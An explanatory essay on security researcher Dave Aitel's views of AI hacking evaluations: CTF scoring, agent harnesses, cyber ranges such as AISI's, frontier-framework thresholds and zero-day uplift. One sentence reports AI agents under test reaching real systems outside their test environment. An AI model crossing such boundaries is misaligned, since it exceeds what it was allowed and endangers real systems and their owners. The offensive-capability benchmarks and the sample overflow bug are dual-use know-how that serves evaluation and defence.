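# Dave Aitel on how AI developers measure and describe hacking risk

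## Who Dave Aitel is and what he is responding to

Dave Aitel is a computer security researcher who has spent his career on the offensive side of the field, where people find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. He was a computer scientist at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, then founded and ran the security firm Immunity, and in 2024 joined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to *Dave Aitel*, his author page at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He also started Dailydave, a public mailing list on vulnerability research. Many posts there were simply advertisements for Immunity's products, according to the archive's introduction to the *Daily Dave Mailing List*.

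Companies that build AI models test them for hacking ability, because a model that could break into computers for anyone who asked would be dangerous to release. Many of the tests are based on capture the flag (CTF), a hacking exercise in which contestants prove they succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The developer then compares the results with its frontier safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

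Aitel doubts that the common ways of scoring models measure hacking ability well. He also doubts that a model that finds software flaws gives an attacker much uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools. He has never combined these doubts into one argument. He raises them in mailing-list posts, often as jokes, and he wrote some of those posts before he worked for an AI developer.

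### What he wrote, and when he joined OpenAI

Lawfare gives only the year he joined OpenAI, 2024. On 5 July 2024 the hosts of the security podcast Three Buddy Problem introduced him as chief executive of Cordyceps Systems, so he most likely joined OpenAI in the second half of that year. He was therefore writing as an outsider up to June 2024 and as an employee from 2025 on. He could have written his posts from late July and November 2024 before or after he joined.

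The texts that bear on AI and hacking, in order:

- 29 August 2023: Aitel, in *DARPA AI Challenge!* (2023), described CORVIDCALL, a program of his that used several language models to find and patch bugs, and objected to ranking models by a single number.
- 12 June 2024: Aitel, in *Felt Vampires in Policy World And You* (2024), made fun of proposals to regulate AI because it can find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.
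- 21 June 2024: in CyberSecPolitics' *Automated LLM Bugfinders* (2024), on his own blog, he went through Google's test of bug-finding models and described the rival system he had built.
- 24 July 2024: Aitel, in *LLMs and refusals* (2024), complained about models that refuse harmless work, and added that he could not see why an uncensored open model of GPT-4's class scared people.
- 2 November 2024: Aitel, in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* (2024), summarised a talk by Marcello Salvati and Dan McInerney on Vulnhuntr, their tool for finding flaws in Python programs, with an aside of his own about "naive metrics".
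- 4 March 2025: Aitel, in *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (2025), called the datasets available for evaluating bug finders "sparse or incomplete".
- 28 March 2025: Aitel, in *OpenAI Security Research* (2025), recommended a post by his employer about its security work and mentioned software of his own that he hoped to demonstrate.
- June 2025: he published an essay in Lawfare with Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher.
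- 8 October 2025: Aitel, in *Offensive AI Con* (2025), reported on a conference and remarked in passing that the published score of XBOW, a company that automates hacking tests of websites, was surely out of date.
- 31 October 2025: he was the guest on Three Buddy Problem's *OpenAI’s Dave Aitel talks Aardvark, economics of bug-hunting with LLMs* (2025), an episode about OpenAI's newly launched AI agent for finding and fixing flaws in code.
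- 7 March 2026: Aitel, in *OpenAI Codex Security* (2026), announced that product's successor and challenged readers to slip a flaw past it.

Aitel doesn't critique CTF tests at length in any of these posts. The closest is the blog post of 21 June 2024, which is mostly advice on how to build a bug finder. (He claimed the post as his own on Twitter the same day, in a message that the security writer the grugq reprinted in his newsletter.) He mentions CTFs twice in it, once to note the poor results a team at Meta got from models on simple CTF-style problems, and once to credit a researcher at New York University with suggesting harder ones. He writes even less in these posts about catastrophic risk from AI in general. The closest he comes is the half-sentence remark on uncensored models in July 2024.

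Aitel knows how these systems work from having built them, but he now works for OpenAI, whose tests are among those in question. His posts link him to a product, Codex Security, rather than to the staff who test models for dangerous abilities. When he announced it to the list, he wrote that "we've released" it and that if the page failed to load, it was probably his fault. Codex Security grew out of Aardvark, the agent from the October podcast, which OpenAI had put into private beta that month (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits*, 2026). OpenAI advertises the product with flaws it has found in widely used open-source software, including three in GnuTLS, a library that encrypts network traffic (OpenAI, *Codex Security now in research preview*). Aitel therefore has a reason to think well of AI bug finders, and his employer has a reason to prefer that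 they not be heavily regulated.

But Aitel was sceptical about regulation before OpenAI paid him, since he wrote the "Felt Vampires" post while running his own company. He wasn't neutral then either. His blog post from the same month shows that he was building bug-finding tools for a living and preparing for an AI bug-finding contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also complained in it that lawmakers had proposed export controls on "the exact things everyone I know is working on".

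Aitel called his March 2026 challenge a "reverse ctf". In an ordinary CTF (capture-the-flag contest), the organiser plants a flaw and contestants look for it. Aitel instead asked his readers to add a flaw to a code repository that Codex Security was monitoring and see whether the product missed it. The flaw had to be one that an attacker could realistically exploit and a human could spot. The challenge therefore tested a defensive tool against people trying to make it fail, without a fixed set of puzzles. It was also decent publicity. Aitel promised a prize but had not yet decided what it would be.

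### How a model takes a CTF test

A tester picks a system with a known flaw, hides a flag where only a successful attacker could read it, and tells the model in ordinary language what to attack. Some tests use no flag and require a simpler proof, such as an input that crashes the program. In the tests Aitel discussed in June 2024, Google's researchers gave models short vulnerable programs from a collection Meta had assembled, and a model succeeded if it wrote a string that crashed the program.

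Aitel ends the post with a test program of his own, which gives a fair idea of the size of these puzzles. It is about forty lines of C that join two pieces of a file path with a slash. If the first piece is the root directory, which is itself written as a slash, the program doesn't add another. Before joining the pieces, it checks that the result will fit in the memory set aside for it, and the bug is in that check. The check leaves room for the added slash only when the first piece is the root, which is the one case where no slash is added.

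Suppose the space is 4,096 bytes, a usual value on Linux. An attacker supplies two pieces, neither of them the root, that total 4,095 characters. The check adds one for the marker that ends every string in C, gets 4,096, and accepts the input. The program then inserts the slash and writes 4,097 bytes, one more than the space holds. To solve this, a model has to find the mismatch and work out the lengths that trigger it. A one-byte overrun may not crash the program, so a tester would probably run it under a tool that detects this kind of memory error.

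A language model only produces text. To let it act, the tester connects it to a harness, software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Naptime, the harness from Google's Project Zero team of security researchers, let the model read source code and run the target in a debugger, a program for pausing other software and inspecting its memory, and the model chose each next step.

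Aitel thought this asked too much of the model. The harness he described on CyberSecPolitics could run the same model on the same puzzle, but in it ordinary Python code decides what happens next and hands small questions to specialised agents, each a model with its own prompt. One agent works out how the program takes its input. Another crafts inputs, and when it gets stuck, the code may randomly send it for advice to an agent equipped with Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints, because, as Aitel put it, "LLMs can't do math". Instead of a full debugger, the agents get a simple tracer that prints every variable as it changes. Aitel was writing about the models of mid-2024, and he allowed that he might get "wronger" as they got smarter.

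The tester also has to settle how many tries the model gets. Google allowed up to twenty, each starting afresh. The Naptime team had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run and found this highly inefficient, as they explain in a passage that mbgsec (2025) reproduces, so they preferred many independent runs. The choice makes a large difference to the score. If a model has probability p of solving a puzzle on a single try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

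1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5 percent and k at twenty, that comes to about 64 percent. So a model that fails nineteen times in twenty will, more often than not, have the puzzle marked as solved. Whether that is the right way to count depends on the consequences of a failed try. Someone looking for bugs in a copy of a program on their own machine can fail repeatedly and lose only computing time, while an intruder on a live network may get caught on the first mistake.

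Much of the format's appeal is that answers are easy to check. In a standard CTF, the harness compares the string the model submits with the flag. In the crash version, it runs the program and checks whether it crashes. No human has to read an essay and decide whether the model understood the flaw. The Naptime team argued that vulnerability discovery suits benchmarks because a machine can confirm a solution "with absolute certainty".

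The tester then reports a solve rate, the share of puzzles that the model solved within the tries allowed. In Google's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at just over half, with GPT-4 close behind. Both models are long obsolete. Google's team emphasized that models did much better on Meta's problems with tools than they had in Meta's own tests.

### From a solve rate to a threshold

Suppose a developer's new model has a solve rate of 80 percent. Developers define the thresholds in their frameworks by what a model could do to real targets, or help a person do, rather than by solve rates. Somebody therefore has to judge whether 80 percent means the model has reached a threshold.

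A low score is the simplest case. If a model fails at puzzles that a competent student can solve, and the harness was adequate, it is hard to believe that the model could break into a well-defended company, so the developer can say with some confidence that it is below the threshold. After a high score, the developer no longer has that reassurance and has to look at harder evidence. It might test the model in a cyber range, a simulated network where the model can try an attack of many linked steps, or bring in outside testers, or ask experts how much the model speeds up their work. People at the company then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they can't tell, they can apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

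The developer first infers from a model's score on puzzles that it can hack real systems, and then infers from that ability that there will be more harm in the world. Aitel's complaints about metrics and datasets are about the first inference. The "Felt Vampires" post disputes the second, and its objection would apply even if every test were perfect.

Outside companies do some of the testing. One is Irregular, a security company whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives a short history of the tests. Researchers began with multiple-choice questions, then used challenges taken from hacking competitions or modelled on them, which were harder "but often unrealistic", and then tasks that isolate one skill, such as exploiting a particular kind of flaw. By the time Irregular wrote, no earlier than November 2025, some recent models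 had solved most of these tasks too, including ones rated hard. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, developers can no longer use it to show that any of them is safely below the threshold.

Irregular's answer is a suite of longer scenarios modelled on real attacks, in which a model must chain many tasks together to reach its target. No model the company had tried had solved any of them. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if the old ones are obsolete, and its result covers only the models available at the time. Still, Aitel's own employer is a customer of Irregular, whose main complaint about single-task tests is that a real operation usually takes more than one task.

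## What hacking tests measure and what they miss

In November 2024, Aitel summarised what Salvati and McInerney had learned from building Vulnhuntr. One lesson was to give a model narrow tasks and demand answers in a fixed format, because models become unreliable when the request is broad. Aitel inferred in brackets that "the naive metrics people are providing are probably not useful". He didn't say which metrics he meant, but the lesson suggests why he doubted them. If a model misses a flaw when a tester asks it to look for bugs in general, but finds the same flaw when asked a series of small questions, its low score on the first test reflects how broad the question was as much as the model's ability.

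The way a tester supplies the code matters too. The Vulnhuntr talk recommended showing the model only the code along the chain of function calls from where a user's input enters a program to where it comes out. Aitel thought this important even for models that can take in huge amounts of text at once.

Aitel was less convinced by the speakers' claim that careful prompt wording is essential. In his experience, wording mattered less as models got larger, and he thought anyone comparing several models should avoid making it a variable. That is sound advice for ranking models but less so for safety testing, because an attacker will use whatever prompt works best with the model at hand, and a shared prompt may work well with one model and poorly with another.

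In an August 2023 post, Aitel wrote that CORVIDCALL could find and patch "essentially 100%" of the bug examples he tried from collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This score proves little, because he gave no count of the examples and no rate of false alarms, and the models may well have seen such public examples in training. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), Google announced in November 2024 what it called the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. That was more than a year after Aitel reported his near-perfect result on textbook bugs.

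Aitel didn't claim that CORVIDCALL had solved the problem. He wrote that in real code, a bug finder must also trace data through the system, build inputs that trigger the flaw and test its assumptions in a debugger. He advised anyone entering DARPA's contest to build for future models rather than current ones. That was good advice, and it also applies to test scores, because a result from this year's model and harness can go out of date within months.

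In the same post, Aitel wrote that there is "no useful IQ score for models or for people". He thought a single ranking hid specific abilities, such as noticing an error in a database query inside a Python program rather than treating the query as just text, or following instructions when the input is long. He found that a leading model's accuracy fell badly once the input filled even an eighth of the allowed space. His quick test was to ask for five Twitter hashtags separated by commas. Weaker models often failed it, including some ranked close to GPT-4 on the leaderboards.

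### What Aitel and Geer wanted instead

By June 2025, Aitel saw finding zero-days in mature, widely deployed software as a candidate for a better test. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) called it "the one true unsaturated evaluation left for LLMs". An evaluation is saturated when the best models already score near the top. This one is hard to saturate because experts have already searched mature software for years, and a model can't have memorised the location of a flaw that nobody has published.

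The two men objected to tests in which a model labels pieces of code "vulnerable" or "safe", or points to the faulty line. Sometimes there is no faulty line. Their example is Spectre, a flaw disclosed in 2018, in which correct pieces of hardware and software combine to let an attacker read secret data. They suggested asking models for inputs that defeat a program's checks. But CTF tests of the kind Google ran in 2024, in which the model has to crash a program, already require something close to that, so their criticism applies more to labelled datasets than to CTFs.

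Aitel and Geer also distinguished hazards from risks. A flaw that lets someone overwrite memory is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. For example, a web server may contain badly flawed code that no outsider's data can ever reach. What they called a "pointing machine" would flag that code anyway, while a "knowing machine" would recognize that it was harmless there. Even a count of real flaws can be misleading, because removing one flaw out of six makes a program noticeably safer but removing one out of 6,000 does not. They considered it an open question which case is typical.

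### The case against CTF scores

Two other researchers, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, have set out the argument against CTF tests at length. They start from the usual three parts of a risk assessment, which are identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A hacking benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to adopt a model that performs a task reliably. But adoption also depends on whether the model saves them money, lets them attack more targets at once, demands little skill and gets past existing defences, and a solve rate doesn't measure these. It also doesn't measure who adopts the model or whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and the harm depends on both.

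To show the difference, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot partway through an attack. They based them on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and worded them neutrally. One question was whether it is possible to read data directly from part of the Linux file system to search it for passwords and keys. They put the questions to three models, five times each, and graded the answers automatically.

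| Model | Questions it did not refuse | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

When the researchers made the malicious purpose plain, the models still complied 64 to 81 percent of the time. Their answers were right about half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate because the models helped people learn known techniques faster but didn't open up new attacks or let a complete novice carry out an attack from start to finish.

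That verdict is the weakest part of the paper. The authors reached it by weighing their list of factors, which someone else could weigh differently. Their questions also left out how an attacker first gets into a network and then moves between machines. All three models are long obsolete. The paper does establish that somebody has to judge how much risk a score implies, and that most benchmark papers had skipped this step. The best reply to the authors' position is that nobody can predict which abilities will turn out to be dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They considered this objection and accepted that their framework was incomplete, but answered that researchers still have to choose what to work on first.

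Google DeepMind approached the problem from the defender's side. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a high score on a CTF about taking software apart doesn't help a company decide what to protect. They wanted to know which stages of an attack AI would make quicker or easier. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Then they used records of past breaches and a study of expert opinion to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or effort. In their view, a good test measures how much a model reduces the time, skill or effort needed at a bottleneck.

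For the tests themselves, Rodriguez and colleagues went back to CTFs, using 50 unpublished ones from an outside company so that the model couldn't have seen the answers. They picked challenges that matched the bottlenecks. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often failed because it made simple syntax errors or repeated small variations on a generic plan.

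The model succeeded 40 percent of the time at staying hidden and avoiding blame, and about 6 percent of the time at exploiting flaws. Exploitation gets most of the attention, but a tester who looked only at that would have missed the area where the model was strongest. The paper criticizes how people choose and interpret CTFs, but it evidently still treats the format as useful.

### One attack or a hundred

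A score on single steps can mislead in both directions. Take an imaginary attack, purely as an illustration, with ten steps that must all succeed. The model has an 80 percent chance at each, and the steps are independent. The chance that the whole attack works is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. Someone who saw "80 percent" and pictured a model that usually breaks in would be badly wrong about any one attack. But an attacker who can launch 100 such attacks should expect about 11 to succeed. The step score overstates the danger to a particular target and understates what a campaign could achieve.

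Retries change the result even more. If the model may try each step three times, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 percent, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 92 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which overstates the chance of success, because a model that fails a step for lack of some skill will probably fail it again.

### Longer and more realistic tests

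Evaluators have mostly accepted the criticism and built longer tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the same reason in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, writing that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73 percent of AISI's expert tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tried it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves breaking into machines, stealing credentials and moving between them.

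The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

If the model's 73 percent success rate on expert CTFs applied to each of the 32 steps, it would complete them all about once in 24,000 attempts. It actually did so in three in ten. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an expert CTF, and the model can go back and try something else within a single run. Critics are right that a CTF score doesn't show how a model will do in a long attack, but in this case multiplying the score across the steps would have greatly underestimated the model.

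AISI soon had to update the results. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack machinery.

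Meanwhile, AISI's short tasks were becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process on each. AISI kept the limit to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task a model could handle. Aitel's complaint about naive metrics applies here in a different form, because the published figure depends on the limit AISI chose.

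Neither range had defenders or penalized models for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy. Nobody planted a way in, and specialists reviewed the network's security design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network, without hints, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In June 2025,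 Aitel and Geer had thought it "firmly beyond current AI capabilities" to work out whether an attacker could actually use a flaw in a particular setting. A model can hardly get through a network like this one without making many such judgments.

The test was still easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Help Net Security lists other gaps. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team monitoring it, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

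AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is plausible for the models' skill, since a better harness or a larger budget might improve the results, but the findings don't establish a minimum rate of success against real companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

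The challenges in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* use real phones, routers, databases and other software in a laboratory, with their normal defences where possible and no planted flaws. Irregular sets the starting position and the objective, such as reading someone's messages, and lets the model choose how to get there. *FrontierCyber* still uses a hidden flag to prove success, as in a CTF.

Because nobody knows the solution in advance, the difficulty of a challenge is also unknown. Irregular estimates it beforehand from factors such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly experts have examined it, then revises the estimate after seeing what models do. It also gives models credit for partial progress. In one case, it installed an app with an unusual name on a phone whose browser should not have been able to list the installed apps. If the name appeared in the model's reasoning, the model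 had probably bypassed the browser's restrictions, even if it never reached its objective.

FrontierCyber also identifies a weakness in the test that Aitel and Geer preferred, hunting for zero-days in the wild. Irregular argues that this gives strong evidence of ability, but that the results depend on the hunters' choice of software, their tools and their luck. Once they disclose a flaw, nobody can use it as a fresh test. Irregular's own benchmark has a milder version of this problem. Its difficulty shifts as companies patch their software and researchers publish flaws, so Irregular only compares models run on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Realistic testing also carries a more basic danger. In 2026 some AI agents under test reached real systems outside the test environment, part of a pattern of agents crossing intended boundaries that Help Net Security's *Cloud Range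 lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) describes.

When it introduced FrontierCyber, Irregular reported that one model had chained several flaws to reach private data on a phone, but it published no scores. That summer, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so he had a reason to find the existing tests inadequate.

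Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws on Irregular's older single-task challenges, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with Sol's 51. A combined score would have hidden that the model had made almost no progress at evading detection, and neither of AISI's earlier ranges would have penalised it for being noisy. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

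AISI, by contrast, described Zero Energy as a hardened network, and the same model got through it every time. The two results are compatible because "hardened" can mean anything from a carefully designed network that nobody is watching to a system with every protection switched on. The meaning matters because OpenAI's framework uses the word to define its Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra using both expert-driven assessments and automated benchmarks, and a solve rate could hardly have settled what counts as hardened.

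### How OpenAI measured Aitel's own product

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, which announced the forerunner of Codex Security, names Aitel as one of eight contributors and gives two kinds of evidence that the tool finds security flaws. Aardvark found 92 percent of the flaws that OpenAI already knew about or had planted in a set of "golden" code repositories. It had also found numerous flaws in open-source projects, and ten of those flaws had received identifiers in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

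The 92 percent is a single number based on known bugs, much like the numbers Aitel had distrusted. It measures how many flaws Aardvark caught, but not how often it raised a false alarm. False alarms matter because most changes to software are harmless. OpenAI put the share that introduce a bug at about 1.2 percent. If a hypothetical scanner caught 92 percent of the bad changes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones, then out of 1,000 changes it would catch 11 of the 12 bad ones and raise about 49 false alarms. More than four in five of its warnings would be wrong. Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it, which should remove many false alarms, but OpenAI published no false-alarm rate.

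Finding the ten catalogued flaws was closer to the test that Aitel and Geer had recommended four months earlier, because the flaws were in real projects and nobody had planted them for Aardvark to find. But the result is hard to compare with others. OpenAI didn't say how many projects it had scanned or how much computing time it had used, and once the maintainers fix the flaws and the details become public, a rival can't repeat the search on equal terms.

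## Whether AI that finds software flaws makes attackers more dangerous

Even a perfect hacking test would not show how much harm an attacker could do with a model. Aitel took up that question in his June 2024 "Felt Vampires" post. In it he makes fun of people who work on cyber policy and calls an AI model a "hamster". He imagines policy teams wondering what size of hamster could lift a second-tier country's hacking force into the first tier. The jokes contain an argument made up of four claims, though he never lays it out in order.

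Aitel thought ranking attackers by sophistication was a waste of time. His example was STORM-0558, Microsoft's name for a China-based group that in 2023 forged login tokens and read email at US government agencies. The operation was skillful when it happened, he wrote, but "the million teams" using the same tricks a month later were minor players, whatever they did to their victims. A table of hacks from the past fifteen years therefore compares operations that were hard at different times.

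He also thought policy people put too much emphasis on counting zero-days, since what matters is "finding the right 0day at the right time". The Taiwanese researcher Orange Tsai had just found a way to attack PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, by exploiting how Windows converts unusual characters. Aitel didn't know how to classify that discovery and joked that it might as well not exist because it didn't fit into a spreadsheet.

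Aitel's third claim was that regulating technology that can find zero-days is "a dead end". The best tools for finding zero-days were fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, and he thought the dumber ones usually worked better. Attackers often don't need a flaw, because they can email people and ask for their passwords or look the passwords up in leaked databases. He was sure that AI could do that too and "that it doesn't matter".

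Aitel wrote that a scary adversary has "huge resources, huge motivation, and huge innovation". He said the big-name attackers would probably automate some of their work with AI, but nobody would become scary overnight by using it.

### What OpenAI's thresholds require

Aitel said the policy world's position was "If AI finds 0day, then it must be regulated". OpenAI's own rules are narrower. Under its current *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". To do so, the model must, without a person doing the work, either run whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or find and exploit flaws that would be useful in a real operation. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model.

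A model can also reach the Critical threshold in two ways, by developing zero-day exploits autonomously or by devising new kinds of attack on hardened targets. If a model does, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Only one of the four routes mentions zero-days by name, and all four require the model to exploit the flaws it finds or carry out an attack. A fuzzer that made a program crash in a thousand ways would not qualify, because a person would still have to work out which crashes were useful and write the exploits.

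In practice, OpenAI gives zero-days more weight than this count suggests. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) described High as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, it cited the model's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI still used the zero-day definition when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

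The framework includes a version of Aitel's objection. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools, and it suggests using those available in 2021 as the baseline. Fuzzers and phishing emails both existed in 2021, but a harm also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. Aitel barely discusses scale or cost in his post.

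Aitel's argument conflicts more with OpenAI's reasons for its Critical threshold than with its reasons for High. At High, OpenAI worries that automation will multiply existing kinds of attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which could happen without any adversary becoming scarier. At Critical, it worries about "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who could hack military or industrial systems, which is much closer to what Aitel ridiculed. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

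A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and warns that a model could give human hackers a massive boost well before it automated their work. But the post also says this kind of misuse is relatively low-stakes while a company can still withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse.

### Why the industry treats hacking as a severe risk

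The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out similar reasoning in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The members mostly worry that AI might let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it might carry out whole attacks by itself. An autonomous system could attack many targets at once, around the clock, and overwhelm the people defending them.

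The Forum names the Morris worm and NotPetya as precedents for the worst case. Only NotPetya fits Aitel's picture of a scary adversary. It caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, and the American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. A single graduate student, without huge resources or any wish to do damage, released the Morris worm in 1988, and it disrupted a sizeable part of the internet of the time.

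Nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, but they use it differently. One of Meta's thresholds requires a model to find and exploit critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them", which comes close to Aitel's point about timing. Another Meta threshold covers widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which don't require a software flaw. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add to expected harm at a severe scale, and doesn't mention zero-days.

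The Frontier Model Forum also admits that most of the frameworks concentrate on novices and barely cover skilled, well-funded groups, which may be capable of the greatest harm. Aitel would presumably agree that these groups may be the most dangerous. The Forum hasn't settled whether the larger danger is one actor carrying out an enormous attack or many novices each doing a bit more damage.

In the posts and essay discussed here, Aitel does not directly address whether hacking belongs among AI's catastrophic risks. The June 2024 post is about what deserves regulators' attention. His employer, OpenAI, states in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that malicious actors are using AI to scale attacks, lower barriers to entry and increase sophistication, but Aitel's own writing doesn't show whether he agrees.

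### Fuzzers and the right zero-day

The claim about fuzzers was reasonable in June 2024, but later evidence has weakened it. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes the 948 more cautiously as "potential issues". Still, people have been running fuzzers against Firefox and Linux for years, so if even a good part of the total holds up, the fuzzers missed many flaws.

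Fernholz also describes a cheaper search by Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup and a security hobbyist. Justicz gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find more that were at least as bad. Two hours later, he had a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz was not a novice, and he spent about $5,000 in all to find several exploits. Nobody is known to have used the Ubuntu flaw in an attack.

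Aitel's argument about regulation was stronger. A law covering every technology that can find zero-days would cover fuzzers, which defenders use all the time. But other restrictions may still be workable. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, which didn't require a legal definition of a bug finder.

Aitel's warning about counting zero-days has held up even better, because the number of flaws found is a very poor measure of danger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced over 23,000 findings, but only 126 published entries came out of them, and only one attack has been confirmed.

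This offers limited reassurance. The count covers only disclosed flaws, so it leaves out any that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. And if the rate stays steady while the number of flaws grows, there will still be more attacks. Google's threat researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

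More zero-days also give an attacker a better chance of having the right one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred is right for a given target, and that each is an independent draw. An attacker with five has about a 5 percent chance of holding at least one that works:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05.

With 200 flaws, the chance of having the right one is about 87 percent. Aitel is correct that the count isn't what matters, but whoever can easily raise it will have the right flaw more often.

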